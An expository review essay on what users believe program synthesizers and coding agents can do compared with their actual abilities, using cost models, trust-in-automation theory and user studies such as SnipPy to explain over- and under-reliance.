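# What users believe program synthesizers can do, what the tools can do, and how the difference affects reliance

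## Program synthesizers and the ways users can be wrong about them

A program synthesizer generates code from a specification of what its user wants, which can be a handful of examples, a demonstration, a sentence, or half-written code with a gap in it. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) classifies these tools by how the user states the intent, which programs the tool could produce, and how it arrives at one of them. The earliest synthesizers, from around 1969, relied on theorem provers and needed a precise logical statement of what the program should do, which is hard to write even for someone who knows the problem well. Most later tools accept looser specifications, which makes them easier to use but also easier to misjudge. Users who expect too much may spend an afternoon on requests that cannot succeed, or accept code with a bug in it, while those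 who expect too little write by hand what the tool would have produced in seconds.

### One task, three kinds of tool

A small task in *Small-Step Live Programming by Example* (Ferdowsifard, Ordookhanians and colleagues, 2020) shows how differently these tools work. A programmer wants to turn a full name, "Augusta Ada King", into the initials "A.A.K", with no dot at the end.

Ferdowsifard and colleagues built SnipPy, which does programming by example. The user supplies inputs with their desired outputs, and the tool searches for a program that fits them. In one example, a programmer who wants to turn a name into initials first types the value that a variable should have, the list A, A, K. SnipPy starts with the variables already in the program and a few constants (−1, 0, 1 and a space). It combines them by the rules of a grammar into larger and larger Python expressions, runs each one on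 the example, and stops when one gives the right value. Here it builds an expression that splits the name at its spaces, then a larger one that takes the first letter of each piece, which produces the list. For the final string, the programmer types "A.A.K". The dot isn't in the input, so SnipPy adds it to the constants and finds `'.'.join(letters)`.

Such a tool can find only programs that its language can express and that its search reaches in the time allowed. SnipPy's grammar has no lists of mixed type, for instance, so no number of examples will produce a program that needs one. Its search stops after seven seconds, which is enough for expressions about three operations deep. Designers have to trade one limit against the other, because a richer language slows the search. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) explains that the makers of FlashFill, a similar tool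 in Excel that fills a column from one or two worked rows, kept it fast by restricting its language or bounding its running time. Users find waits of more than a second or two frustrating.

The resulting limits can seem odd. SnipPy can write a list comprehension, which is a compact loop, but it commonly fails on a statement inside a loop where each pass needs the previous pass's result, such as `sum = sum + i`. So a programmer who builds the initials up letter by letter will probably get nothing, while one who wants the same result but splits the name first gets an answer within seconds.

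A language model can generate a program from a description, without examples. Given the sentence "write a function that turns a full name into initials separated by dots", it produces the code piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. It does not run the code during this process. The model can write anything that its programming language allows, within limits set by what its training text contained and by its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

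Hernandez and colleagues measured how much the form of a request matters. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long since overtaken, 25 programming tasks a hundred times each, and counted a task as solved if at least one attempt passed every test. GPT-4o solved 15 tasks when given up to 200 input-output examples and no description, 13 when given only a description, and 18 when given both. The effect varied widely between tasks. When asked to return the middle character of a string, GPT-4o succeeded in 9 of 100 attempts from examples and in all 100 from the description. On a task based on the game Mastermind, it succeeded 38 times from examples, never from the description, and 80 times from both. Although the scores are old, one phrasing of a request is still a poor test of whether a model can do the job.

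A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, reads the results and tries again, with little step-by-step direction. For the initials task, it would find where the project handles names, add the function, write a few tests, run them and report back. Any current agent can easily handle a task this small. Agents have more trouble with long tasks and with tasks whose results are hard for a person or a program to check.

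The usual measure of task length is the 50% time horizon, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the time humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. An AI with a ten-hour horizon therefore fails about half of ten-hour tasks, which is easy to forget when reading a headline figure. Difficulty for an AI also does not rise evenly with human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

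Checkability matters because developers train models largely on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The evaluation organisation METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress that is getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks that the best models complete had been doubling every four months, but when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The benchmark *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gives agents software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Some of these ask for a working copy of an existing product. Ordinary tests cannot easily establish whether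 the copy's interface looks and behaves properly, so the benchmark adds a second AI agent that operates the finished product and checks it.

### Why code can fit the specification and still be wrong

Suppose the programmer gives only one example, in which "Augusta Ada King" becomes "A.A.K". Quite different rules fit this example, and they give different outputs for the next name in the file.

| Rule | Augusta Ada King | Ludwig van Beethoven |
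|---|---|---|
| First letter of every word | A.A.K | L.v.B |
| Every capital letter | A.A.K | L.B |
| Characters 1, 9 and 13 | A.A.K | L.a.e |
| Always print "A.A.K" | A.A.K | A.A.K |

The last two rules are silly, and designers can exclude or demote such programs. SnipPy, for example, never returns a program that uses no variable. The choice between the first two rules has no right answer until somebody decides what should happen to "van".

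Le and colleagues formally define a specification φ as a set of constraints, which in the simplest case are input-output pairs. In their definitions, a program satisfies φ if it meets every constraint, and a synthesis algorithm is sound if every program it returns satisfies φ. Soundness is a guarantee about φ only. The function the user has in mind is one of the programs that satisfy φ, if the tool's language can express it, but the tool may return another.

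That set can be very large. Le and colleagues mention sets of up to 10<sup>50</sup> programs, which synthesizers store in a compressed form because they could never list them all. Even the short exercises on strings, lists and streams in *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) often had thousands or tens of thousands of valid programs. *SynGuar* (2021) points out that when there are too few examples, a program picked arbitrarily may work well only on those examples. Further examples shrink the set, and a well-chosen one shrinks it quickly. A single row for Beethoven eliminates at least three of the four rules above. Tools also rank the candidates, preferring the sort of program people tend to want. Le and colleagues consider ranking very helpful but not a complete solution.

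A request written as a sentence leaves the same kind of gap. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from a list of integers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this can mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A language model will typically write tidy, working code for the first reading, which is wrong for a user who meant the second. Lahiri describes such output as plausible by construction and not correct by construction. The initials example is ambiguous too, since many people put a dot after the last letter and "initials separated by dots" does not quite rule that out.

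A language model's code can miss what the user meant. Unlike the output of a sound search, it can also fail the examples in the prompt, because nothing in the generation step tests it against them. An agent can catch some of these failures by running tests. But if the agent misreads the request and writes the tests itself, the tests will contain the same mistake as the code, and the code will pass. Even tests written carefully by a person cover only finitely many inputs. The problem grows on long tasks because, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the specification barely constrains the details of the implementation and no test suite written in advance can cover what the user wanted.

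Even a formal specification can fail to capture what the user wants. Lahiri describes one that a language model wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both inputs, and no element to occur twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that a formal statement derived from a user's description may fall short of the intent, and that the description will probably not contain what is missing. Only the user can supply the missing information.

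### The gap, and four beliefs that can be mistaken

People who use a tool form a mental model of it, a set of working beliefs about what it can do and how it responds. After watching 13 programmers work with SnipPy, Ferdowsifard and colleagues coined the term "user-synthesizer gap" for the difference between what a user believes a synthesizer can do and what it can actually do. Users may overestimate the tool and waste time on requests it cannot meet, or underestimate it and not use it.

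They explain the gap with two terms from the design theorist Donald Norman. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a user wants and knowing which actions will achieve it. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of working out what state the system is in and whether the action succeeded. A synthesizer narrows the gulf of execution by writing the next line, but it also opens a new one, because the programmer must now work out whether the synthesizer is suited to writing that line.

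"Ability" covers a good deal here, and it helps to pull apart four beliefs that a user can get wrong independently of one another.

Users can be wrong about a synthesizer's scope, meaning which tasks it can do. A programmer who sees SnipPy write a list comprehension and concludes that it can handle loops in general has made this mistake. Ferdowsifard and colleagues think the problem is milder for tools confined to one domain, because users can infer roughly where the tool stops from the limits of the domain. A general-purpose language model has no such limits to guide them. Beliefs about what agents can do also become outdated. If the length of feasible tasks doubles every four months, a belief that was accurate in January is an underestimate by summer.

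Users can also be wrong about the specification a tool needs. GPT-4o needed a sentence describing the middle-character task, but a user who gave it only examples, and saw it fail nine times in ten, might well have concluded that the task was beyond it. Habits learned with one kind of tool can also mislead users of another. Hernandez and colleagues tested PushGP, a search method that evolves programs from examples, and found that it solved 17 tasks with 200 examples but 14 with 50. With the same reduction, GPT-4o working from examples alone solved just one fewer task, and it did better on some tasks. Its successes on the middle-character task rose from 9 to 34. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a long list of examples can dilute the information that matters.

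Users can also be wrong about whether a particular piece of generated code is correct, even if they understand the tool very well in general. Le and colleagues quote John Walkenbach, who wrote Excel textbooks, as expecting many FlashFill users to look at a few filled cells and assume that it had worked. Looking at the results is a good check for a column of twelve names but almost useless for a column of fifty thousand. Reading the generated program may not help much either, partly because such programs can be hard to read and partly because users are often unsure what they want in rare cases they have not yet seen.

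The last belief is about how much time the tool saves after accounting for the time spent writing the specification, waiting, and checking and repairing the output. A user can correctly expect the tool to produce the right initials but still be mistaken in thinking that asking for them was quicker than typing one line of Python.

Evidence about one of these beliefs is of little use for judging the others. A study in which programmers accept wrong code doesn't show whether they know which tasks to attempt with a synthesizer, and timing programmers doesn't show whether their code is correct.

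### Trust and reliance

Research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers had supplied a vocabulary for these mistakes well before language models could write code. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation, meaning the operator's voluntary choice to switch it on or off, from its misuse and its disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can show itself as a failure to monitor the machine. Disuse is neglect or underutilization, and false alarms are a common cause. (They also had a term for bad decisions higher up: abuse, where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for what that does to the people who work with it.)

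*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See also distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour. Beliefs about a tool shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the tool, and the user acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Relying on a program synthesizer involves two decisions, whether to hand over the task and whether to accept the output with or without checking it. Over-reliance is using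 the tool, or accepting its output, when its ability does not justify doing so. Under-reliance is avoiding the tool, or rejecting its output, when its ability would have justified using it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) apply both terms to people who review code written by agents. Some reviewers may approve plausible code without adequate scrutiny, while others may reject useful code despite sufficient evidence.

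Under these definitions, reliance is appropriate when the tool's ability justifies it, regardless of the outcome. A programmer who merges an agent's work unread and finds no bug may still have over-relied. Accepting wrong output once after a sensible check is not necessarily over-reliance.

How much a user should rely on a program synthesizer's ability depends on what happens to its output. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares a patch that a developer reads before accepting with an identical patch that an agent commits without review. A subtle error in the unreviewed patch stays hidden until the software fails in production, so the developer needs better evidence before letting the agent commit without review.

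Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe two properties that matter for synthesizers. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. A user with poor resolution trusts a weak tool almost as much as a strong one. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function at a particular time or to the whole system. A developer who trusts an agent "about 80%" for everything, from renaming a variable to choosing an architecture, may be well calibrated on average but wrong about nearly every task.

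Even well-calibrated trust does not fully determine whether people rely on a tool. Lee and See note that operators sometimes leave trusted automation switched off because they have no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Programmers also sometimes accept code they doubt because checking it would take longer than the code seems to be worth.

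## How a wrong belief turns into too much or too little use

Even a badly wrong belief about a synthesizer does harm only if it changes whether the user hands over the task or checks the result. Comparing the minutes each choice would take shows when this happens.

### A simple cost model

The model below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A programmer faces a task that takes *M* minutes by hand. With a synthesizer, she spends *a* minutes writing the specification and running the tool, which returns correct code with probability *p*. Checking the code takes her *v* minutes. If she accepts wrong code, she loses *L* minutes in all to finding the fault later, undoing the damage and doing the task properly. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that a check finds every error and that when she finds one, she discards the code and does the task by hand.

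| Option | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Work by hand | M |
| Use the tool and check | a + v + (1 − p)M |
| Use the tool and skip the check | a + (1 − p)L |

Using the tool and checking its output is better than working by hand when p is greater than (a + v)/M. Skipping the check saves v minutes every time, but a failure then loses L minutes instead of M, so skipping is better than checking when p is greater than 1 − v/(L − M).

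If a = 3, v = 6, M = 30 and L = 150, the thresholds are 0.30 and 0.95. If the tool succeeds less than 30% of the time on tasks like this one, the programmer should write the code herself. Between 30% and 95%, she should use the tool and check its output. Above 95%, she should accept the output without reading it.

A similar model already exists for code completion. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) derives a threshold on the probability that a programmer accepts a suggestion. The threshold depends on how long the programmer spends writing code after rejecting a suggestion and editing it after accepting one. Checking takes enough time to deserve its own term in such a model. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an earlier study in which programmers using the completion tool Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions.

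The thresholds depend on the task as much as on the tool. For a throwaway script, where an accepted error wastes only 40 minutes, skipping the check is worthwhile once p reaches 0.40. For payment software, where an error might waste 3,000 minutes, p must reach 0.998. In the worked example, checking is never the best option if it takes more than about 22 minutes. The programmer should then write the code by hand if p is below 0.82 and accept the tool's code unread if p is above it, so a slight improvement in the tool can take her from no reliance to complete reliance.

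Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove that jumps like this occur across a broad class of models. In their model, a worker chooses a probability of delegating and an amount of checking effort, with diminishing returns to checking. For any amount of checking, the worker's expected benefit is linear in the probability of delegating, so the best choice is to delegate always or never. Two workers who differ only slightly in how well they spot errors can work in entirely different ways.

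A programmer who slightly misjudges p near a threshold loses little time, because the options there take nearly the same time on average. Her employer may lose more. Suppose an accepted error wastes 150 minutes, 40 of them hers and the rest her colleagues' or customers'. She knows that p is 0.8. Checking would take an average of 15 minutes of her time and skipping the check takes 11, so she skips it, which takes an average of 33 minutes of everyone's time in total. Huang and colleagues show that workers can over-delegate in this way without any false beliefs. Unread code in a company's repository is therefore weak evidence that its developers overestimate their tools.

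### What each mistake costs

With the thresholds at 0.30 and 0.95, four wrong beliefs work out as follows.

| Believed chance | True chance | What the user does | Expected cost | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | Uses the tool and checks | 36 | 30, by hand |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | Works by hand | 30 | 15, tool with check |
| 0.98 | 0.8 | Uses the tool, skips the check | 33 | 15, tool with check |
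| 0.4 | 0.9 | Uses the tool and checks | 12 | 12, tool with check |

The user in the last row loses no time despite being off by 50 percentage points. The user in the third row loses 18 minutes from an error of only 18 points, which leaves her slightly worse off than if she had never opened the tool.

The beliefs in the top two rows are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, but a user who overestimates the tool loses 6 minutes, while one who underestimates it forgoes a saving of 15. A user who checks the output and gives up after one failure can lose at most 9 minutes by overestimating the tool, the length of a single attempt. Refusing a tool that was certain to succeed wastes at least 21 minutes.

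Users do not always give up after one failure, though. On a task that the tool cannot do, each further attempt takes another 9 minutes. Two attempts waste 18 minutes, more than the 15 that a user who underestimates the tool fails to save. Five waste 45, and the task is still not done. Ferdowsifard and colleagues thought overestimation was the worse error, though they also expected the gap to close with use. Retrying is not foolish, since a different phrasing sometimes works, but a badly phrased request and an impossible one can fail in the same way.

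A high opinion of the tool can lead to more retries, even when the user reasons correctly. Suppose each attempt at a task within the tool's scope succeeds half the time, and the user stops once the chance of success on the next attempt drops below 0.30. If every attempt fails, a user who starts out 80% sure that the task is within scope stops after two attempts and 18 minutes, while one who starts out 98% sure stops after six attempts and 54 minutes. Both update their beliefs perfectly, but the second needs to see more failures before it is more reasonable to doubt the tool than the prompt.

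Overestimates that lead a user to skip the check waste more time and are harder to notice. In the third row, the programmer has spent only 3 minutes when they move on to something else. The other 30 minutes, an average over many tasks, are spent later, possibly by someone else.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the effect of a wrong belief about the tool's error rate when checks can miss faults. A fault takes κ minutes to find on average, so a check of V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e<sup>−V/κ</sup>, and the worker chooses V according to how often the tool seems to be wrong. If κ is 5 minutes, a caught fault takes 10 minutes to repair and a missed one takes 600 minutes later, checking is not worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. If the tool is wrong much more often than that, but the worker believes its error rate is a tenth of the true one,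 the worker initially saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 overall once the time spent on missed faults is counted. A worker who believes errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes. In deciding how much to check, too much trust therefore wastes more time than too little, the reverse of the result for a single checked attempt.

Lijo also tested the prediction, using AI reviewers rather than people. When a reviewer was given an error rate ten times too low, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each business brief than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. These results support the logic of the model but don't show how human reviewers would respond.

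Users can therefore do worse with a better tool. Suppose p rises from 0.80 to 0.90, while a user's estimate of it rises from 0.90 to 0.98. She stops checking, and her expected loss of time rises from 15 minutes to 18. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find the same effect in a theoretical model of workers who divide limited effort among many projects. When workers judge the AI accurately, a more capable AI always raises their joint output. When they overrate it, they withdraw effort too fast, and over some range output falls as the AI improves. Workers who underrate it still gain from each improvement, but more slowly.

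### Why the errors correct themselves differently

Users who overestimate a tool tend to keep using it and see evidence that they were wrong, whereas users who underestimate it miss that evidence because they stop using it. If 100 programmers each try a tool that succeeds eight times in ten, about 20 will see it fail on the first attempt. Any who give up then will never see the successes that would have changed their minds. If the tool instead succeeds one time in ten, about ten programmers will start with a success and overestimate it, but they will keep using it and, within a few tasks, see enough failures to correct their opinion.

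Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that it can occur even if people only use the tool less rather than give it up. In his example, a learner draws two payoffs from a distribution with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and if it is negative, only one more. The final average is below zero about 59% of the time, and its mean is −0.14, because ten new payoffs largely correct a start that was too high, while one does little to correct a start that was too low. Learners who weigh the evidence by Bayes' rule are right on average, but Denrell proves that, for normally distributed payoffs, most of them still end up with estimates that are too low. The bias shrinks as observations accumulate, so it persists in people who stop using the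 tool.

Underuse gets worse as synthesizers improve, because a programmer who gave up on one for good reason has no chance to see that its successor can do the job.

The argument that overestimates correct themselves holds only where failures are visible. If a tool returns nothing, or its code crashes at once, the user can correct a mistaken belief about its scope within minutes. But a user who accepts code unread learns nothing from it until a bug surfaces, if she ever sees it. Skipping the check therefore removes the evidence that could show her she ought to be checking. Justifying unchecked use also takes a good deal of evidence. By a standard formula that Lijo uses, being 95% confident that a tool is wrong less than 0.85% of the time requires 352 checked drafts in a row without a fault. Even the 0.95 threshold in the worked example requires 59.

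Rejecting code can also hide evidence. A programmer who discards a generated function and writes her own seldom checks whether the discarded one worked. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* analyses a related case, in which a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy learns whether a machine's advice was right only by doing it. The doctor may never settle whether the machine's judgment is better than their own, or may wrongly conclude that it is.

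People revise their beliefs slowly, even with clear feedback. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers, so they knew its exact accuracy on each task. Participants adjusted their estimates of this accuracy in the right direction, but at roughly half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. Those estimates predicted whether participants accepted the assistant's answer better than confidence in their own ability did.

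Expecting too much of a tool may also lead a user to rely on it too little. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), a study of how developers use generative AI, describes infrequent users who expected too much and others who expected too little. Both kinds of expectation appeared to lead users to explore little, or to give up early when their first attempts failed. If so, one disappointment can turn a user who relies on the tool too much into one who relies on it too little and has nothing to correct their new belief.

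Comparisons between users and non-users are consistent with this account but don't prove it. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), nine developers who had never programmed with AI gave programming without it the same average rating as 48 users did, but rated programming with it much lower. Nine people is a very small sample, and some of them may avoid the tools because they dislike them. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants judged kinds of failure that can result from delegating work to agents. Those who had experienced a given failure rated it as less severe, and were more willing to delegate again, than those who had only imagined it. Experience may have taught them that such failures are manageable, or the people most alarmed by failures may have stopped delegating early and so met fewer of them.

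### Guessing from one task to the next

The cost model gives the programmer one belief about one task. In practice, she has seen the tool do some things and has to guess whether it can do others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the pattern of these guesses the human generalization function. It gives a person's belief that a model will answer a question correctly, once that person has seen the model's answer to a different question. Methods for predicting an agent's success before it starts a task try to replace these guesses with estimates.

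A benchmark scores every model on the same questions. People, however, choose what to ask a model according to what they believe it can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's human-deployed performance as

Σ<sub>x</sub> h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 otherwise, and h(x | f) is the share of x among the questions people give to model f. Because h depends on f, people may give a better model questions that nobody would give a worse one.

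Their example uses two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, so it is at least as good as A on every question. A user who tries A learns that it can do arithmetic and uses it only for that, so every answer is right. A user who sees B do multivariable calculus assumes it can also do single-variable calculus, which is easier, uses it for all three, and gets wrong answers to every single-variable question. SnipPy's uneven ability with loops can lead users to make the same mistake.

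Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible whenever the better model makes at least one mistake and the worse one gets at least one question right. Their proof uses an extreme case in which users send the better model only a question it gets wrong and the worse model only a question it gets right, so the better model scores 0 and the worse one scores 1. The proof does not show how often real users cause such a reversal.

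Whether a flip does any harm depends on whether the user checks the answers. Suppose she has ten questions of each kind, with the same times per question as before. If she checks every answer, A takes her 690 minutes, most of it spent doing calculus by hand, and B takes 570. B saves her two hours even though its accuracy in use is lower. If she accepts every answer unread, A takes 630 minutes and B takes 1,590.

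To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements over 79 tasks. Of these, 57 came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on academic and professional subjects, and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its response to another, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs, nobody changed their estimate, so in later rounds the researchers favoured pairs that seemed likely to produce a change.

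The changes followed a pattern. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict from the text of the two questions whether a belief would change. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a prediction based only on whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60. The average chance of a change, as predicted by BERT, was higher after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

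Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models, from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to GPT-4, by how well people's likely beliefs matched what each model got right. For a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, GPT-4 did best, with a score of 0.569. Its lead shrank as mistakes became more serious, and it came last for a user who demanded 99% confidence. They conclude that large models can give users false confidence when mistakes are serious.

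The differences behind that conclusion are small. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca, the best, scored 0.392. At 90%, GPT-4 still led. The beliefs in this comparison were also BERT's estimates of what people would think, not answers from people who had used the eight models. A more reliable finding is that every model, large or small, scored low. At 99%, the score is almost entirely the average disbelief in wrong answers, so a score near 0.38 means that people would have given those answers about a 60% chance of being right. The questions were general and included no programming tasks, and all eight models are long obsolete.

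One explanation for the poor guesses is that people apply to machines a rule that works for other people. Someone who can do hard sums can usually do easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this in *Human Learning about AI* with 414 school mathematics problems. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, and lowered their opinion of it more after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

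Overestimates of an AI can persist even after users see it fail many times. In a second experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI and saw after each whether their pick had succeeded. People did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI did far better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to choose a person for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. At the end, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything, perhaps because they took its success on hard problems as a sign that it would succeed on easy ones. That share fell to 15% when the researchers removed the AI's name, its typing effect and other human touches.

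The same rule can also lead people to use a tool too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot that was highly accurate overall. Some saw near misses and others saw bizarre answers, though parents had rated the two kinds equally unhelpful. Of those who saw near misses, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw bizarre answers.

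Beliefs also carry over between tasks that have little in common. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly finds that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

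*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. In the experiment, 577 people saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. The errors fell on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Errors on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on complex ones, although they did lower participants' stated expectations of AI more. Average bids were 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five, a drop of 6 cents. If participants had expected to succeed as often as the tool had in the demonstration, it would have been worth 20 cents less to them after five errors than after one. But they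 had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted their own skill rather than the tool's.

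## Observed sessions with synthesizers that work from examples

The cost model predicts when a wrong belief about a synthesizer does harm. Most of what researchers know about which wrong beliefs people form comes from observing them in sessions of an hour or two, usually with one or two dozen participants per study. The earliest reports concern programming by demonstration, in which the user performs a task and the tool infers a program that repeats it.

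### Lau's three systems

In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) looks back on three such systems she had helped build. No technology of this kind had yet been widely adopted, and she thought poor usability was a critical reason.

CoScripter recorded what a user did on the web, such as searching for a house, as a list of steps in near-English that other people could replay. The steps had no formal grammar, so the tool had to guess what each one meant. A wrong guess partway through usually made the remaining steps go wrong, but CoScripter would still report that it had finished successfully. Lau saw that this confused users. Few watched closely enough to notice when a run had failed, and the tool's message encouraged them to believe that particular run had worked.

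Sheepdog learned Windows administration procedures, such as repairing a laptop's network settings, from recordings of experts. Nobody could read the learned procedures, and the only way to see what one would do was to run it. System administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau remarks that 99% accuracy might seem good enough for most systems, but that users quickly lose faith if the remaining 1% can be destructive.

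The cost model supports the administrators' refusal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a procedure saves 20 minutes per run but one run in a hundred destroys 3,000 minutes of work. The average loss is 30 minutes per run, which exceeds the saving, so refusing to use the procedure is correct even though it works 99 times out of 100. Nothing in Lau's account suggests that the administrators had the odds wrong, though their refusal would look like under-reliance to an observer.

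SMARTedit was a text editor that learned a repetitive edit from the user's changes to the first line or two. Because it was a separate program, people felt they would finish simple edits sooner by hand than by switching to it. Some CoScripter users similarly complained that finding the right script took longer than doing the job. People used automation only for long or tedious tasks, but Lau thought it could have helped with others too. If so, they underestimated the time it would save, but she gives no timings, so their estimates may have been correct.

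*Debugging into Existence with Program Synthesis* (Frankel, Segal and Peleg, 2025) reports the same judgement and does include task times. The tool, DeSynt, works inside a debugger. The programmer leaves a gap in the code and types the value it should produce each time the program reaches it, and DeSynt looks for an expression that fits. Six of the ten students in the study had the tool, but three of them did not use it on the first task, which was to keep moving circles inside a canvas. One of the three explained that coding a solution seemed faster than telling the tool what to do. The three who used DeSynt finished in 3.5 to 8.5 minutes, while the seven who worked without it took 9.9 minutes on average, counting one who ran out of time. The students who passed up DeSynt may therefore have underestimated it, but those who had the tool chose whether to use it, and the faster programmers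 may have been more willing to try it.

Lau drew five guidelines from her cases:

1. Detect failure and fail gracefully.
2. Make it easy to correct the system.
3. Encourage trust by presenting a model that users can understand.
4. Enable partial automation.
5. Consider the perceived value of automation.

The first guideline came partly from SMARTedit. If the user made a slip while demonstrating an edit, or wanted an edit that the tool could not express, no candidate program remained and SMARTedit stopped making predictions. The user had to start again without knowing which had happened. The third guideline reflects complaints about instructions such as "set the CharWeight to 1", which meant "make the text bold". The fourth came from early versions of Sheepdog, in which an instant message popping up halfway through a procedure could make the procedure fail.

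Lau based all this on user studies and informal feedback, and does not report how many people had each problem. The guidelines are still relevant, though. On the second guideline, Katz and Peleg (2025) report in *ScooPy* that users of a recent example-based tool still had to re-enter all their examples to fix one typing error.

### Thirteen programmers and SnipPy

The study that named the user-synthesizer gap was more systematic. Ferdowsifard and colleagues recruited 13 programmers with 3 to 23 years of experience, all moderately familiar with Python, for two-hour remote sessions. Each solved two easy exercises and two harder ones, with up to 35 minutes per exercise. The easy ones were turning a name into initials and finding the smallest and largest numbers in a list. The harder ones were counting the characters that occur more than once and deciding whether a string could be rotated into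 a palindrome.

Each participant did one easy and one harder exercise with SnipPy and the other two without it. The editor displayed the values of variables in both conditions. Participants could search the web when working without SnipPy. When working with it, they had no web access but could use the synthesizer as much or as little as they liked.

Ferdowsifard and colleagues counted a call to the synthesizer as useful if a non-trivial part of the resulting code ended up in the participant's final program. They also measured how much of that program SnipPy had written. The averages were as follows.

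| Exercise | Useful calls | Share of final code written by SnipPy |
|---|---|---|
| Initials | 61% | 47% |
| Smallest and largest | 36% | 66% |
| Repeated characters | 36% | 28% |
| Rotated palindrome | 27% | 18% |

Most calls to SnipPy failed to help on three of the four exercises. The tool could still be useful when most calls failed. On the second exercise, only about a third of the calls were useful, but SnipPy wrote two thirds of the code. How much it wrote depended heavily on how the programmer split up the problem. One participant got 83% of the repeated-characters program from SnipPy, while another made no useful call on the same exercise.

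Ferdowsifard and colleagues conclude that SnipPy helped users solve harder problems faster, but their evidence is weak. On the palindrome exercise, the median session was about a fifth shorter with SnipPy, but the average was almost the same. On the easy exercises, average sessions were longer with SnipPy. The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical significance.

A very common cause of failed calls was trying to generate loop statements like `sum = sum + i`. Even participants who had used synthesizers before tried this. They understandably expected it to work, since Python programmers routinely write such loops and SnipPy lets them ask for a value on any line.

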